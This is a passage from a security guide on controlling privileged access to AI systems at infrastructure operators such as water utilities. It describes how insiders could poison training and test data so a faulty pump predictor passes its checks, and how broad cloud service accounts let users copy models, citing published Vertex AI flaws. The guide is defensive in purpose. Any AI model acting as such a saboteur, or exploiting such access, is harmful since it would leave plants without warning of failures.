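The logs score only 7 because altering them damages nothing directly. But they may be the only evidence of tampering with the other items, so they take the rank of the most important item they record. The assistant's index appears twice because a false part number wastes a delivery, while a false instruction for isolating a pump could kill someone. Moving the safety procedures into a separate collection lets the utility apply strict rules to a few hundred documents and lighter ones to the thousands of catalogue pages.

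The ranking has to depend on the equipment a model affects, which may be far more important than the computer it runs on. The water-sector example in CISA's inventory guide ranks pumps, chemical dosing and supervisory control systems as high and operator workstations as low. The predictor might run on an ordinary office server, but if it stops warning of failures, the utility can lose a high-ranked pump.

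None of the three systems sends commands to equipment. If the utility later let the predictor slow a pump automatically, its total score would rise from 10 to 12. In its AI guidance, CISA urges caution with systems that directly influence control, because a problem can escalate before operators notice it. A new connection is therefore a reason to rescore an item.

### Step three: divide the roles

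Separation of duties means dividing a sensitive task so that no single person can both complete and hide it. For a change to an AI system, the proposer writes down the change and the reason for it. The approver decides whether it should happen, someone else makes it in the live system, and an auditor later checks that the live system matches the approved change. The proposer can also carry out the change, provided the approver is independent of both tasks.

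The example utility applies this to all its high-ranked items. Changes to medium-ranked items need a second person's approval, and changes to low-ranked items only need to be recorded. The last two columns of the table show how many people were technically able to make each change before and after the exercise.

| Kind of change | Proposes | Approves | Carries out | Able before | Able after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
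| Predictor's training data | Data engineer | Maintenance supervisor | Data engineer | 14 | 3 |
| Predictor's version or alarm threshold | Data engineer | Reliability engineer | Platform engineer | 9 | 2 |
| Assistant's system prompt | Technician | Safety engineer | Platform engineer | 11 | 2 |
| Safety procedures in the index | Technician | Safety engineer | Document controller | 46 | 2 |
| Agent's prompt or tools | Maintenance planner | Operations manager | Platform engineer | 9 | 2 |
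| Service accounts and keys | Platform engineer | Operations manager | Identity administrator | 12 | 2 |
| Log settings and stored logs | Security analyst | Operations manager | Security analyst | 9 | 2 |

One internal auditor, who has read-only access and no other role, checks every kind of change.

Before the exercise, 56 people held at least one of these rights, and the nine members of the data team each held all seven. The other 47 were 37 engineering and maintenance staff with access to the shared folder, five contractors who labelled training data, three IT administrators and two support engineers at the assistant's vendor. Nobody had a formal duty to approve anything. Now 11 people can make changes, eight can approve them and one audits. The contractors still label data, but they deliver it to a holding area, and a data engineer loads it after approval.

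These numbers have to come from the systems' access lists, including groups nested inside other groups, because job titles will miss most of the 46. A lower count is also not a complete measure of safety, because the two platform engineers can each alter the predictor, the assistant and the agent, which gives them more power than anyone else in the new arrangement. The utility could divide the systems between them, but then if one engineer fell ill, changes to that engineer's systems would stop. It therefore lets both keep access to all three and treats their access as needing the most care.

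Some pairs of rights are dangerous in one person's hands even if each is harmless alone.

| One right | Should not go with | What one person could do with both |
|---|---|---|
| Editing training data | Approving the resulting model | Label the signs of a coming failure as normal, then approve a model that ignores them |
| Editing training data | Choosing the test data | Make a faulty model pass its test |
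| Changing a prompt, procedure or tool | Administering the change logs | Make a change and erase the record |
| Choosing an agent's tools | Managing its service account | Give the agent a new ability and the access to use it |
| Making or approving a change | Auditing it | Report their own bad change as correct |

Operators may overlook the test data. If a saboteur relabels the test readings as well as the training data, the sabotaged model will appear to score well, and an approver who has never touched the training set can still approve it. The reliability engineers at the example utility therefore keep their own file of past pump failures, which the data engineers cannot open, and test every new version against it.

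Software can also hold a dangerous combination of roles. In NIST's maintenance example, the operator updates the model based on what maintenance the equipment turned out to need, so completed work orders become training data. If the example utility's agent could close the orders it writes, it would help label the data for the predictor's next version, and a wrongly closed order could train the predictor to treat a failing pump as healthy. The agent may therefore open orders, but only a technician who has inspected the pump may close them.

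Official guidance on these combinations is limited. In its outline, NIST explains how to apply least privilege to people, services and AI agents, but does not include separation of duties among the controls it lists. NIST describes the list as incomplete and assumes that the operator already has a general set of security controls, which does include separation of duties. Operators still have to decide which AI tasks to separate. The January 2026 outline was still the latest overlay text on NIST's project page in October, when NIST renamed the project *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*.

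### A central team or control by each plant

Someone senior has to answer for the whole arrangement, and in many companies it is unclear who. *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI* (Crichton, Ji and colleagues, 2024) reports on a workshop with US infrastructure operators and officials, where one participant called AI risk a "hot potato" that executives toss to one another. The most common solution was to share the responsibility or add it to an existing officer's job, typically the chief data officer's. More companies may have decided who is responsible since 2024. Giving the job to an existing officer seems workable if that officer has authority over the plants, but sharing it can leave each executive assuming that another is handling it.

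Below that level, the operator has to choose between a central AI team and control by each plant. A central team concentrates scarce skills and can keep a single inventory. Unlike a plant with two engineers, it also has enough people to separate duties. But its staff may not know that a certain pump has always run hot, so they are poorly placed to judge a new alarm threshold, and one bad change can reach every site. Under plant control, the people deciding know the equipment, and a mistake usually stays local. But the plants' prompts and thresholds tend to drift apart until nobody can tell which differences are deliberate.

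An operator with several sites should probably divide control by role, with central staff carrying out changes and plant staff approving them. The example utility does this for the predictor and the assistant. The engineer who makes a change and the person who approves it then have different managers, which makes it harder for one manager to push a change through. However, approval takes longer, and plant staff may approve changes they do not understand. Proposals should therefore describe the practical effect, such as "the six intake pumps will no longer raise an alert at this level of vibration", and put the code in an attachment.

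### What a utility with three technical staff can do

Many water utilities could not fill half the posts in the role table. Crichton and colleagues found that small providers struggle to hire people with AI and security skills, and that they may be unable to follow standards written without their input. A utility with three technical staff can still separate the most dangerous rights by having one person make changes, another approve them, and the third manage the accounts and logs.

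If the person who manages the logs stands in for an absent approver, they can approve a bad change and then delete the evidence. An operations supervisor is a better stand-in, because judging a change to a prompt or an alarm threshold takes more knowledge of pumps than of AI. Changes that aren't urgent should wait until the approver returns. The utility should let any of the three role holders switch a model off or return it to the last approved version without a second signature, and review the decision the next day.

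The three also need someone outside the group to check their work. A parent council or security provider can hold a copy of the logs that none of the three can delete. Crichton and colleagues recommend expanding mutual assistance, in which operators lend one another staff during emergencies or share the work of vetting products. Two neighbouring utilities could extend the idea by auditing each other's AI changes every few months.

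A small utility can also reduce the number of rights it has to divide. If it buys a finished predictor, does no fine-tuning and limits its agent to drafting work orders for a person to submit, much of the role table no longer applies. Some of the power then passes to the vendor's engineers, so the contract should require them to notify the utility and get its approval before they change anything. The contract should also let the utility turn off AI features on its own, as CISA's AI guidance recommends.

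### How the inventory and the roles go wrong

An inventory starts to go out of date as soon as the operator finishes it. CISA's guide calls for an update whenever a device enters or leaves the system, even under emergency change authority, and the same rule makes sense for models and prompts. An engineer who fixes a prompt during an emergency is unlikely to think of the inventory, so whoever reviews the change the next day should check that the inventory entry matches it.

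**Unlisted pilots** are trials that a team started with permission but never registered, so they differ from tools that staff use without approval. A typical pilot begins with a copy of last year's plant data and a temporary key, and six months later a shift supervisor relies on its output. Signs of an unlisted pilot include a service account with no matching inventory entry, an unexplained cloud charge, or regular traffic from the plant database to an unfamiliar address. Comparing the inventory with the accounts and bills every month will catch most of these pilots. Setting every pilot's key to expire on a fixed date will catch many of the others, because someone will complain when the pilot stops working.

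Shared accounts undermine the role table. If four engineers use one administrator login, nobody can tell from the log which of them changed the threshold, and one person can both propose and approve a change. The signs include a login that is active in two places at once, activity while its supposed owner is on leave, and approvals that follow proposals within seconds from the same computer. Software accounts have the same problem. NIST suggests separate identities for the software that trains a model, runs it and monitors it, and CISA's AI guidance says logs should distinguish an AI system from ordinary users and machines. Otherwise, nobody can tell whether the agent or a planner cancelled a work order.

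**Owners who have left** are easy to find by comparing the inventory with the payroll. Other signs are expiry warnings that bounce back, keys that nobody has replaced for a year and change requests that wait for weeks. Owners who have moved to another department are harder to spot because they are still on the payroll. They may also keep approving requests out of habit while knowing less and less about what the model does. The operator will find most of these cases by asking every owner each quarter to confirm that they are still responsible and to state what the item is for. The deputy can take over at once, but should start by comparing the live prompt, threshold or dataset with the last approved version, in case the previous owner changed it before leaving.

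## Checking the people who hold privileged AI roles

After dividing the roles, the example utility has 20 people who can change, approve or audit its AI systems. It has to judge whether each of them is suitable, and reassess them for as long as they hold the role. Most operators know how to check someone at hiring, but people's circumstances change after they join, and an insider may be most dangerous in the hour after being dismissed.

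### Checks before access

Australia's enhanced rules require background checks for critical workers by June 2028. Under the March 2026 draft from the Department of Home Affairs, a worker in Australia can qualify for access to critical systems by passing a check by AusCheck, the Department's background-checking service, or by already holding a Negative Vetting 1 (NV1) clearance. The government's vetting agency grants NV1 clearances to people who handle information classified up to SECRET. The table compares these two options with the checks in two North American industries.

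| Check | What it examines | Formal repeat |
|---|---|---|
| AusCheck | Identity, criminal history, right to work, and a security assessment by ASIO, Australia's domestic intelligence agency | At least every 5 years, under the draft |
| NV1 clearance | Identity, citizenship, police records, ten years of personal history, finances, referees, online presence, and an ASIO assessment | Every 10 years |
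| CIP-004 assessment, for North American electricity | Identity and seven years of criminal history | At least every 7 years |
| Unescorted access at US nuclear plants | Identity, employment, credit and criminal history, referees, and a psychological assessment | Every 5 years, or 3 for some roles, including network administrators |

The Australian check differs from the electricity checks mainly because it includes an intelligence assessment. ASIO can check names against information about espionage or sabotage that no employer could buy. The Department gave this as its reason for refusing to accept companies' own vetting as equivalent. AusCheck reports its results, and the operator then decides whether the person is suitable.

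Few utilities can obtain an NV1 clearance for staff on request, because it normally requires Australian citizenship and a sponsor in government or the defence industry. In practice, accepting the clearance helps people who already have one from an earlier job. Someone waiting for a clearance would need an AusCheck background check in the meantime. A clearance holder would have to renew the clearance before it lapsed or pass an AusCheck check.

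The draft makes an exception for critical workers outside Australia who can obtain neither. The operator must describe the risk of employing them in its risk management program and, as soon as reasonably practicable, record what it is doing to reduce that risk. The Department does not treat any foreign check as equivalent. This leaves a gap for AI, because the engineer with the most control over a vendor's model may work overseas and face the lightest check. The operator can reduce the risk by having someone in Australia review and release that engineer's changes. The operator should check the five-year interval and the wording of the exception against the compiled Rules, because both come from the draft.

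Operators subject only to the baseline rules can choose how they check workers. In a fact sheet on personnel hazards, CISC (2025) describes background checks as useful but optional for these operators, and cites IT administrators with unrestricted rights as an example of critical workers. CISC also expects operators to hold short-term contractors to the same standard as permanent staff in similar positions, so a contractor who spends six weeks tuning the example utility's pump predictor needs the same assessment as the permanent data engineers.

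US nuclear plants have the strictest checks. Supervisors review each worker every year, workers must report their own arrests, and everyone with unescorted access must report worrying behaviour by colleagues. These checks seem proportionate where sabotage could release radiation. A water utility could adopt the reporting duties cheaply without the nuclear plants' psychological tests.

### What vetting can and cannot predict

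A background check can catch a false qualification, a serious conviction or a known link to a hostile state. It is much worse at predicting who will turn against an employer years later. In a 2013 study of more than 120 British insider cases, the UK's Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure found that 76% of the acts were self-initiated, while only 6% involved people who had deliberately infiltrated the organisation.

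Criminal records are also a weak signal. Just under a third of the saboteurs in the 2005 US study had been arrested before. Brame and colleagues estimated in *Pediatrics* (2012) that about 30% of Americans in general have been arrested by age 23, excluding minor traffic offences. The comparison is rough because the two groups differ in age and period, but it gives little reason to think that an arrest record helps identify future saboteurs.

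Sabotage is rare, which makes it even harder to predict. Suppose, for illustration, that one in 1,000 privileged workers will commit sabotage, and a check flags half of the saboteurs and 5% of everyone else. Among 1,000 workers, it would flag about 50 innocent people and have an even chance of catching the one saboteur, which works out to about 100 false alarms for each saboteur caught. Any check for a very rare act has this problem unless its false-positive rate is tiny. Vetting may also deter some people from applying, but this is hard to measure because they never appear in the records.

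A standard background check can miss a conviction that is directly relevant to the job. Opexus, a Washington company that supplies software to more than 45 US federal agencies, hired Muneeb Akhter in October 2023 and his twin brother Sohaib in March 2024. Both had pleaded guilty in June 2015 to conspiring to access a government computer without authorisation, and a judge had sentenced both to prison. According to CyberScoop's *Opexus claims background checks missed red flags on twins*, the company had run seven-year checks on both brothers and said the checks were consistent with industry standards.

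A seven-year check in October 2023 goes back only to October 2016, 16 months after the guilty pleas. CIP-004 uses the same period, so an electricity company that did only what the standard requires could have made the same mistake. Opexus has since extended its standard check to ten years. But an internet search of either name would have revealed the crimes, which the press had covered widely. Muneeb's sentence of three years and three months also extended into the seven-year period, so a careful look at his employment history might have raised questions.

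### The case against heavier vetting

Operators complained to the Department of Home Affairs about delay, cost and duplication. The Department aims to complete an AusCheck check within 20 business days, and it met that target for 86.28% of checks in 2024–25. Demand will presumably rise before the June 2028 deadline. The Department is working on reforms, including letting workers carry a check from one employer to another. While waiting for a check, a new engineer can work on a test copy of the model that isn't connected to the plant. The Department has told the regulators who set utility prices about the new requirements, but smaller operators may still have to pay before they can recover the money.

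Privacy and fairness are harder to deal with. A credit file or psychological assessment exposes much that has nothing to do with the job. Recent migrants may lack ten years of checkable history, and an old conviction can exclude someone who has long since changed. An operator can keep the result and discard the underlying file, tell the person what counted against them, and let them respond before deciding. It can also offer them a role in which someone else must approve every change they make. These steps reduce the unfairness but do not remove it, particularly when an intelligence agency will not disclose its reasons.

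AI specialists are also scarce, and many can find work that requires no vetting, so it is best to keep the number of privileged roles small. The example utility could reserve its most thorough checks for the two platform engineers, the two identity administrators and the two security analysts who control the logs, while still giving every critical worker the check the law requires.

Beyond that legal minimum, most utilities would probably gain more from requiring a second approval on each important change than from investigating the people making them more deeply. Vetting mainly addresses malice, while an independent approver can also catch an honest mistake or a change that a caller has tricked an engineer into making.

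### False identities in remote hiring

A background check is useless if the applicant is using someone else's identity. North Korean IT workers have exploited this on a large scale by applying for remote jobs under stolen identities. An accomplice in the target country keeps the employer's laptops running in a home, known as a laptop farm, so that the workers appear to be local.

American prosecutors announced in June 2025 that such workers had obtained jobs at more than 100 US companies, using the identities of more than 80 Americans. In one scheme, workers accessed export-controlled data at a defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment. The following month, a court sentenced an Arizona woman to eight and a half years in prison for running a laptop farm that served workers at 309 US companies. These figures cover only the schemes that investigators uncovered, so the true total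 is probably higher.

Poor work will not necessarily expose these people. Nisos (2026), which investigates employment fraud and received a job application from a suspected North Korean worker, warns that some are among their employers' top performers. Nisos sells protection against such fraud, but its warning is plausible because a worker who wants to keep being paid has good reason to do the job well.

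Employers therefore need to establish that the applicant is both the person on the identity document and the person who later logs in. For a privileged AI role, the simplest method is to meet the person once. The example utility could compare the person's face with the document at its office, then hand over the laptop and a physical security key. If the new engineer lives far away, a trusted third party can do this. If anyone asks to have the laptop sent to a different address, the employer should pause the process until someone has investigated the request. A video interview alone is weak evidence of identity because attackers have already used deepfake personas to apply for remote technical jobs in Australia.

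### Approving the role and reviewing it

Passing a check makes someone eligible for a privileged role, but the operator should still approve each right separately. At the example utility, the approval lists the role, the systems it covers, the reason and an end date. The owner of the affected system signs the approval, because a recruiter cannot know whether a data engineer also needs to edit the assistant's prompt. Before signing, the owner checks the request against the list of dangerous combinations.

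The Australian draft also requires operators to watch for developments that may affect a worker's suitability and to act on them. This matters because bad experiences at work triggered most of the attacks in the 2005 study. Relevant developments include a disciplinary dispute, sudden financial trouble, an arrest, threats, or questions from an outsider about the plant. None of these proves bad intent. A worker who expects to lose the job for admitting to debts will hide them, so the first response should usually be a conversation and an offer of help. If the concern is serious, the operator can require a second person for all of that worker's changes while it investigates.

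Different departments often know different things about the same person. A manager knows about the dispute, while IT knows that the engineer has started copying model files at night. CISA's updated *Insider Threat Mitigation Guide*, published on 9 September 2026, recommends a group drawn from physical security, human resources, IT, legal and privacy staff, according to Security Today's *CISA Expands Insider Threat Guidance* (2026). Inside Privacy notes that CISA had already published separate advice in January on assembling such a team. The example utility needs only a short meeting each quarter, with a privacy officer present to stop the group from collecting gossip. Software that monitors staff behaviour can add evidence, but it should not make the decision.

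Anyone who changes jobs should need a new approval. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, notes that organisations rarely adjust people's privileges when their roles change, so permissions build up. Suppose one of the example utility's data engineers becomes a reliability engineer, whose job includes approving versions of the predictor. If the engineer keeps the old rights over training data, they will hold one of the dangerous combinations. The utility should remove the old rights before adding the new ones, and limit any overlap for handover to a few days of read-only access.

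### What CISA's 2026 guide adds

CISA has updated the guide for the first time since 2020, adding material on AI, remote work, dismissals, access control and visitor screening. For remote work, CISA highlights home internet connections and company equipment, documents and extra storage devices kept outside the office. For involuntary departures, it advises employers to coordinate with IT and security, remove physical and remote access according to risk, recover equipment, and prevent the person from returning unescorted.

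Reports disagree about what CISA's AI material covers. Infosecurity Magazine and SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026) describe it as covering AI used to manipulate or deceive employees, with no broader assessment of AI's part in insider risk. But Security Today reports that CISA also warns of privileged insiders who poison training data, alter model parameters or expose sensitive information through unapproved AI tools. CISA's announcement of the changes matches the narrower description, so the critics may have relied on it. If Security Today's fuller account is right, CISA does recognise the central risk of privileged AI roles, though the responses it recommends are general: training staff, securing existing tools, classifying data and reviewing the agreements that govern AI use.

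The criticism that seems valid is about software. SecureWorld quotes several security executives, most of whose companies sell related products, and some of them argue that AI agents and service accounts should now count as insiders. They have a commercial interest in saying so, but an insider programme built around human resources and physical security does have trouble with agents. An agent has no manager to notice a change in its behaviour and no last day at work. The gap is most serious when the person who built the agent leaves.

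### The Akhter brothers' dismissal

In February 2025 Opexus discovered Sohaib Akhter's conviction and decided to dismiss both brothers. It told them so in a remote meeting on the afternoon of 18 February. The times below come from the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2026), where Opexus appears as "Company-1".

| Time on 18 February | Event |
|---|---|
| About 4:50 p.m. | The company dismisses the brothers. Sohaib's remote connection and Windows account stop working. |
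| 4:55 p.m. | Sohaib tries to connect and fails. Muneeb connects and tells his brother that he still has access. |
| 4:56 p.m. | Muneeb locks other users out of a government agency's database and deletes it. |
| 4:58 p.m. | He deletes a Department of Homeland Security database. |
| 4:59 p.m. | He asks an AI tool how to clear system logs after deleting databases. |
| 5:44 p.m. | He asks the tool how to clear the event and application logs on a Windows server. |
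| 5:52 p.m. | The deletions end, after about 96 databases. |
| 6:22–6:28 p.m. | He copies about 1,805 files belonging to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission from his work laptop to a USB drive. |

Three days later, an accomplice wiped both brothers' work laptops by reinstalling their operating systems. Prosecutors said the brothers turned to the AI tool when they did not know the commands they needed. Muneeb had started deleting databases before the first query in the timeline, and the tool was not the target. It probably saved him time, because he could look for a way to hide the evidence without reading technical manuals.

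Muneeb pleaded guilty on 15 April 2026 to two counts of computer fraud and two of wire fraud, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's case page, *United States vs. Muneeb Akhter and Sohaib Akhter*. Sohaib signed a plea agreement the same day but changed his mind partway through the hearing. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2026) allowed prosecutors to use his signed statement of facts at trial. On 7 May a jury convicted Sohaib of conspiracy to commit computer fraud, password trafficking and illegal possession of a firearm. The password charge arose because he looked up a member of the public's password on 1 February, 17 days before his dismissal, and gave it to his brother.

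The U.S. Department of Justice's *Federal Jury Convicts Virgina Man on Charges Relating to the Deletion* says the deletions took "several hours", but according to the indictment they happened within 56 minutes. The court was due to sentence Sohaib on 9 September. The case page, last updated in July, lists a sentencing hearing for 16 December 2026 but doesn't say which brother it is for.

Several agencies temporarily lost the systems they use to handle freedom of information requests, according to the Senate HELP Committee's *Chair Cassidy Seeks Answers on Opexus Cyber Breach, Calls for More Safeguards*. The Record, citing Bloomberg, reports that some agencies permanently lost several days of requests. Opexus admitted mishandling the dismissals and said it had helped customers restore data.

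The deletions were over about an hour after the dismissal. An electricity company could comply with CIP-004, which allows 24 hours to remove access, and still lose everything the person could reach. Opexus shut out one brother on time, so it evidently could have shut out the other. The operator therefore needs someone to confirm that every account is closed before the dismissal meeting starts. If two people leaving are close to each other, it should remove their access at the same time.

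### A timed departure procedure

Closing a departing AI engineer's account may not end all the access the engineer set up. An API key, a string of characters that lets a program use a service, may still work for anyone who has a copy. Engineers sometimes paste these keys into notebooks, which are files that combine code, notes and results, or schedule notebooks to run every night. An agent that the engineer built may also keep acting through its own service account. A US defence counterintelligence bulletin found that 44% of the organisations surveyed had little or no visibility into what their AI agents were doing, according to FedScoop's *Why federal agencies need to rethink trusted access*.

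The example utility uses this procedure when it dismisses someone with a privileged AI role.

| Time | Action |
|---|---|
| The day before | List the person's accounts, keys, notebooks, scheduled jobs and agents. Copy the notebooks and logs to a place the person cannot reach. Move live systems to new keys that the person has never seen. |
| Ten minutes before the meeting | Disable the main account, remote access and all logins to model platforms and cloud services. End open sessions. Revoke the old keys. Suspend the person's scheduled jobs and any agent they control. |
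| Five minutes before | A second administrator checks each item and tells the manager that the meeting can start. |
| Within an hour | Change any shared passwords. Check vendors' websites for separate logins. Restart essential agents under a new owner, with a new service account. |
| The same day | Collect the laptop, badge, security keys and storage drives. Tell vendors' support desks and colleagues that the person can no longer request or approve changes. |
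| By the end of the next day | Compare live prompts, thresholds, model files and agents' tools with the last approved versions. Confirm that access to protected documents has ended. |
| Within a week | Review every change the person made or approved in the past 90 days. Retrain no model on data they handled until this is complete. |
| After 30 days | Search the logs for attempts to use the old accounts and keys. Delete any agent that nobody has claimed. |

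The utility creates the replacement key before revoking the old one because revoking a key that the pump predictor still used could stop its warnings. Ending open sessions is a separate step because some systems let a logged-in user continue after an administrator disables the account. The 90-day review period is a judgement, but insider incidents took an average of 81 days to contain in research that CISA cites, so reviewing only the final week would probably be too short.

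If the utility unexpectedly discovers something alarming, as Opexus did, it should suspend access first and make its other preparations afterwards. A mistaken suspension is unpleasant for an innocent engineer, but the utility can restore access and apologize. For a remote worker, the utility also locks the laptop during the meeting and sends a courier to collect it. Muneeb Akhter copied the files from his work laptop about an hour and a half after his dismissal, so closing his network accounts would not have been enough.

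Most people leave on good terms, and treating them all as suspects would damage the trust that staff need to report concerns. But CISC describes a contractor who, on resigning, downloaded a facility's technical plans and operational data to a personal drive. So when an engineer resigns, the example utility removes their rights to change models and to export data in bulk the same day, but leaves them enough access for a handover. The engineer spends part of the notice period showing a successor what each agent does, which account it uses and how to stop it. On the last day, the utility follows the same steps as for a dismissal, but the engineer can help.

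## Granting and limiting privileged access

Eleven people at the example utility are allowed to change its AI systems, but none of them needs privileged access all the time. A platform engineer who installs a new version of the pump predictor every two months needs it for perhaps two hours each time. The utility therefore gives its engineers ordinary accounts and requires them to request privileged access for each task.

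The table lists the steps in handling such a request and matches each to a control in SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security and privacy controls. The last column shows whether NIST includes the control in its moderate baseline, the set it recommends for systems whose failure would cause serious but not catastrophic harm.

| Step | What happens | Control | In the moderate baseline? |
|---|---|---|---|
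| Named identity | The engineer uses an account that belongs to one person | IA-2 | Yes |
| Phishing-resistant login | A physical key helps prove who the engineer is | IA-2(1) | Yes, but weaker second factors also qualify |
| Narrow role | The role permits only the engineer's own tasks | AC-6 | Yes |
| Just-in-time access | The platform adds a privileged right for one task | AC-2(6) | No |
| Dual authorisation | The action waits until two people approve it | AC-3(2) | No |
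| Recorded session | The platform keeps a copy of what the engineer does | AU-14 | No |
| Automatic expiry | Temporary access ends at a set time | AC-2(2) | Yes |
| Emergency account | Someone bypasses the normal route and triggers an alarm | AC-3(10) | No |

Four of the eight controls fall outside the baseline. An operator could fully meet the baseline and still run software that lets an engineer change a model alone at any hour.

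### NIST's overlays for AI

NIST is adapting the catalogue to AI through overlays, which explain how to apply general controls to a specific kind of system. It plans to cover five uses: generative models, predictive models, single agents, groups of agents, and the work of AI developers. These overlays will be voluntary.

They are also late. NIST first planned to publish a draft for comment early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025, then moved the target to the quarter ending in June 2026. By late October it had published only a concept paper and the January outline. NIST hopes to finish the series in 2027 if it has the resources. It renamed the project after an executive order of 29 September requiring US agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". NIST has not altered older documents, so operators will find the outline under the old name,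 COSAiS.

The outline goes further than most general guidance on least privilege, which means giving each person or program only the access its task requires. NIST would restrict each service account to specific datasets, model files and computing resources. It also expects access needs to change as a model moves from training to use to maintenance, so at the example utility, permission to load training data could lapse between rounds of training. Under other entries, the baseline configuration would also cover data pipelines and model settings, and monitoring tools would track every interaction with the training data.

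The outline does not include just-in-time access, dual authorisation or session recording in its worked examples or its list of further candidates. It also leaves the utility's maintenance assistant and agent to later volumes. A separate NIST draft, SP 800-239, covers access and management in AI data centres. According to Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security*, the draft emphasises the data centre's duties more than its tenants', so it offers less guidance to a utility that rents computing power. Comments on that draft closed on 25 September 2026.

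### Proving who is asking

Each request must come from one named person, not a shared login. The login must also resist phishing, in which an attacker lures someone to a fake login page and relays whatever they type to the real one, so one-time codes offer limited protection. RAND (2024), a US research organisation, cites a criminal service, reportedly sold for $400 a month, that could get past multi-factor login. It also cites the 2022 breach of Uber, in which the attacker got past an authentication app. According to Uber, a contractor received repeated login prompts and eventually accepted one.

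A physical security key signs a message tied to the address of the website in the browser, so a signature made for a fake site does not work on the real one, and the engineer has no code to give away. The key does not help if malware already controls the engineer's laptop, since the malware can use the session once the engineer logs in.

### How a narrow role can turn out to be wide

AI platforms often do work for a person through service accounts that may have far more access than the person does. In 2024, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found this problem in Vertex AI, Google's cloud service for training and running models. Unit 42's *ModeLeak* describes two flaws. Anyone allowed to create a custom training job could choose the code that ran in it. The job ran under a service account with wide default rights and, according to SC Media, much more access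 than a person needed to launch the job. Permission to create a job therefore gave that person access to data stores across the whole project that they had no right to read.

The researchers exploited the other flaw by deploying a doctored model in a test project and using its access to copy every other deployed model, including the weights that fine-tuning had added. Google fixed both flaws. Unit 42 advised operators to let very few people deploy models in a project that holds sensitive ones, and to keep test and production environments separate.

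Default permissions remained broad after those fixes. In January 2026 the security company XM Cyber reported that users with minimal permissions could take over powerful service accounts in Vertex AI, and that Google had called the services "working as intended". Two months later, Unit 42's *Double Agents* showed that a deployed agent's default account could read every file stored in the customer's project. Google revised its documentation and recommended that customers supply their own service account with only the permissions the agent needs. Both research teams work for companies that sell cloud security, but Google's recommendation supports their main point.

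A service account with broad read access could undo the separation of duties at the example utility. If the reliability engineers' private test file sits in the same cloud project as the training jobs, and the jobs' service account can read the whole project, a data engineer could write a job that reads the file and trains the predictor to pass the test. The file's access list would still look correct to anyone checking which people can open it.

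An engineer can therefore use their own access rights plus those of every account whose code they can choose. The utility should move the test file to a separate project and give training jobs an account that can read only the approved training set. It can check this by running a harmless training job that tries to open the test file and confirming that the attempt fails. It should repeat the check after major platform updates, because suppliers change their default settings.

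### Two hours at a time

Just-in-time access gives an engineer a privileged right for one task and a short time, then revokes it automatically. If an operator has 12 administrators with permanent rights, each account is privileged for all 8,760 hours of the year, for a total of 105,120 hours. If the administrators instead receive 300 two-hour grants a year between them, the total is 600 hours, or 0.6% of the original figure.

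This greatly limits what a thief can do with a stolen account. The chance that a given account holds privileged rights at a random moment falls from 100% to about 0.6%. When the account doesn't hold them, the thief has to submit a request, which an approver may question, and the account's real owner should hear about it. The protection is weaker against a patient attacker. Each administrator receives an average of 25 grants a year, or about one a fortnight, so malware that stays on a laptop for a month will probably be there when one arrives. Administrators should therefore do privileged work on a computer that they do not use for email or browsing.

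The 175-fold reduction in hours of privileged access does not imply an equal reduction in insider risk. A saboteur needs only one of the 300 grants, and a trusted engineer who regularly updates the predictor can easily find a plausible reason to request one. Two hours is also long enough to do damage. Muneeb Akhter's deletions at Opexus took 56 minutes, and adding a sentence to a system prompt takes about a minute.

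Just-in-time access still helps somewhat against insiders. The engineer has to state a reason, which an auditor can later compare with what the engineer did. Each grant can cover one system, so permission to update the predictor does not also give access to the agent's settings. Dismissals are safer too, because the employee usually has no privileged access that IT could forget to revoke. If Opexus had used such a system, Muneeb would probably have needed someone to approve a new request minutes after the company dismissed him.

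### Which actions need two approvals

Dual authorisation is a technical rule that lets an action run only after two authorised people approve it. It addresses the trusted insider more directly, because a plausible reason is no longer enough to get an action approved if the second person examines the action itself. At the example utility, the two people are the engineer who carries out the action and the approver from the role table.

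| Two approvals | One person, with an automatic notice to the others |
|---|---|
| Put a new version of a high-ranked model into service | Return to the last approved version |
| Change a high-ranked prompt, alarm threshold or set of tools | Make the same change in a test copy |
| Let a model or agent write to plant systems | Remove that access |
| Export model weights, a training set or logs in bulk | Read a configuration or a single log entry |
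| Create an administrator or change the approval rules | Suspend an account |
| Delete logs or backups | Copy logs to the protected archive |

Expanding privileges should generally require two people's approval, but any one authorised operator should be able to reduce them. NIST warns operators using dual authorisation to consider the danger of delay when public safety requires an immediate response. An operator who sees the agent issuing absurd work orders at 3 a.m. should be able to stop it without first waking a manager.

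Switching off the predictor can also be a form of sabotage, because it leaves the 40 pumps that depend on it without early warning. One person is still allowed to do this alone, but the system immediately alerts the control room and the reliability manager. If the predictor stays off, the maintenance team restarts manual checks.

Changes to the approval rules should also require dual authorisation. Otherwise, an administrator could turn off dual authorisation, make a change and turn it back on. Each approval also needs to apply to one exact file, which the platform can identify by its hash, so that an engineer can't get approval for one model file and install another.

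### Why approvers wave requests through

A second approval adds little if the approver approves requests out of habit. There seems to be little direct research on how often this happens with changes to AI systems, but studies of other tasks give reason to worry. In a 2005 experiment published in *Nature*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Reading a change request is a different task, but malicious requests are far rarer than one in a hundred, so an approver has even less reason to expect one.

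Adding more approvers helps less than it would if each checked requests independently. Two people who each independently missed 30% of bad requests would both miss only 9%. The real figure is likely to be higher because the second person sees the first signature and may assume that the first person checked.

The operator can help approvers give each request enough attention by sending them fewer requests. If 60 of the 300 grants a year involve an action that needs two approvals, the approvers see slightly more than one such request a week and can reasonably spend half an hour on each. Requiring a second signature on everything, including work in test copies, would teach approvers to sign quickly. SP 800-53 also suggests rotating the people who give dual authorisation, which makes collusion harder.

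Approvers also need to understand what they are approving. The best evidence for this comes from a supplier.

### Suppliers' engineers and the "digital escorts"

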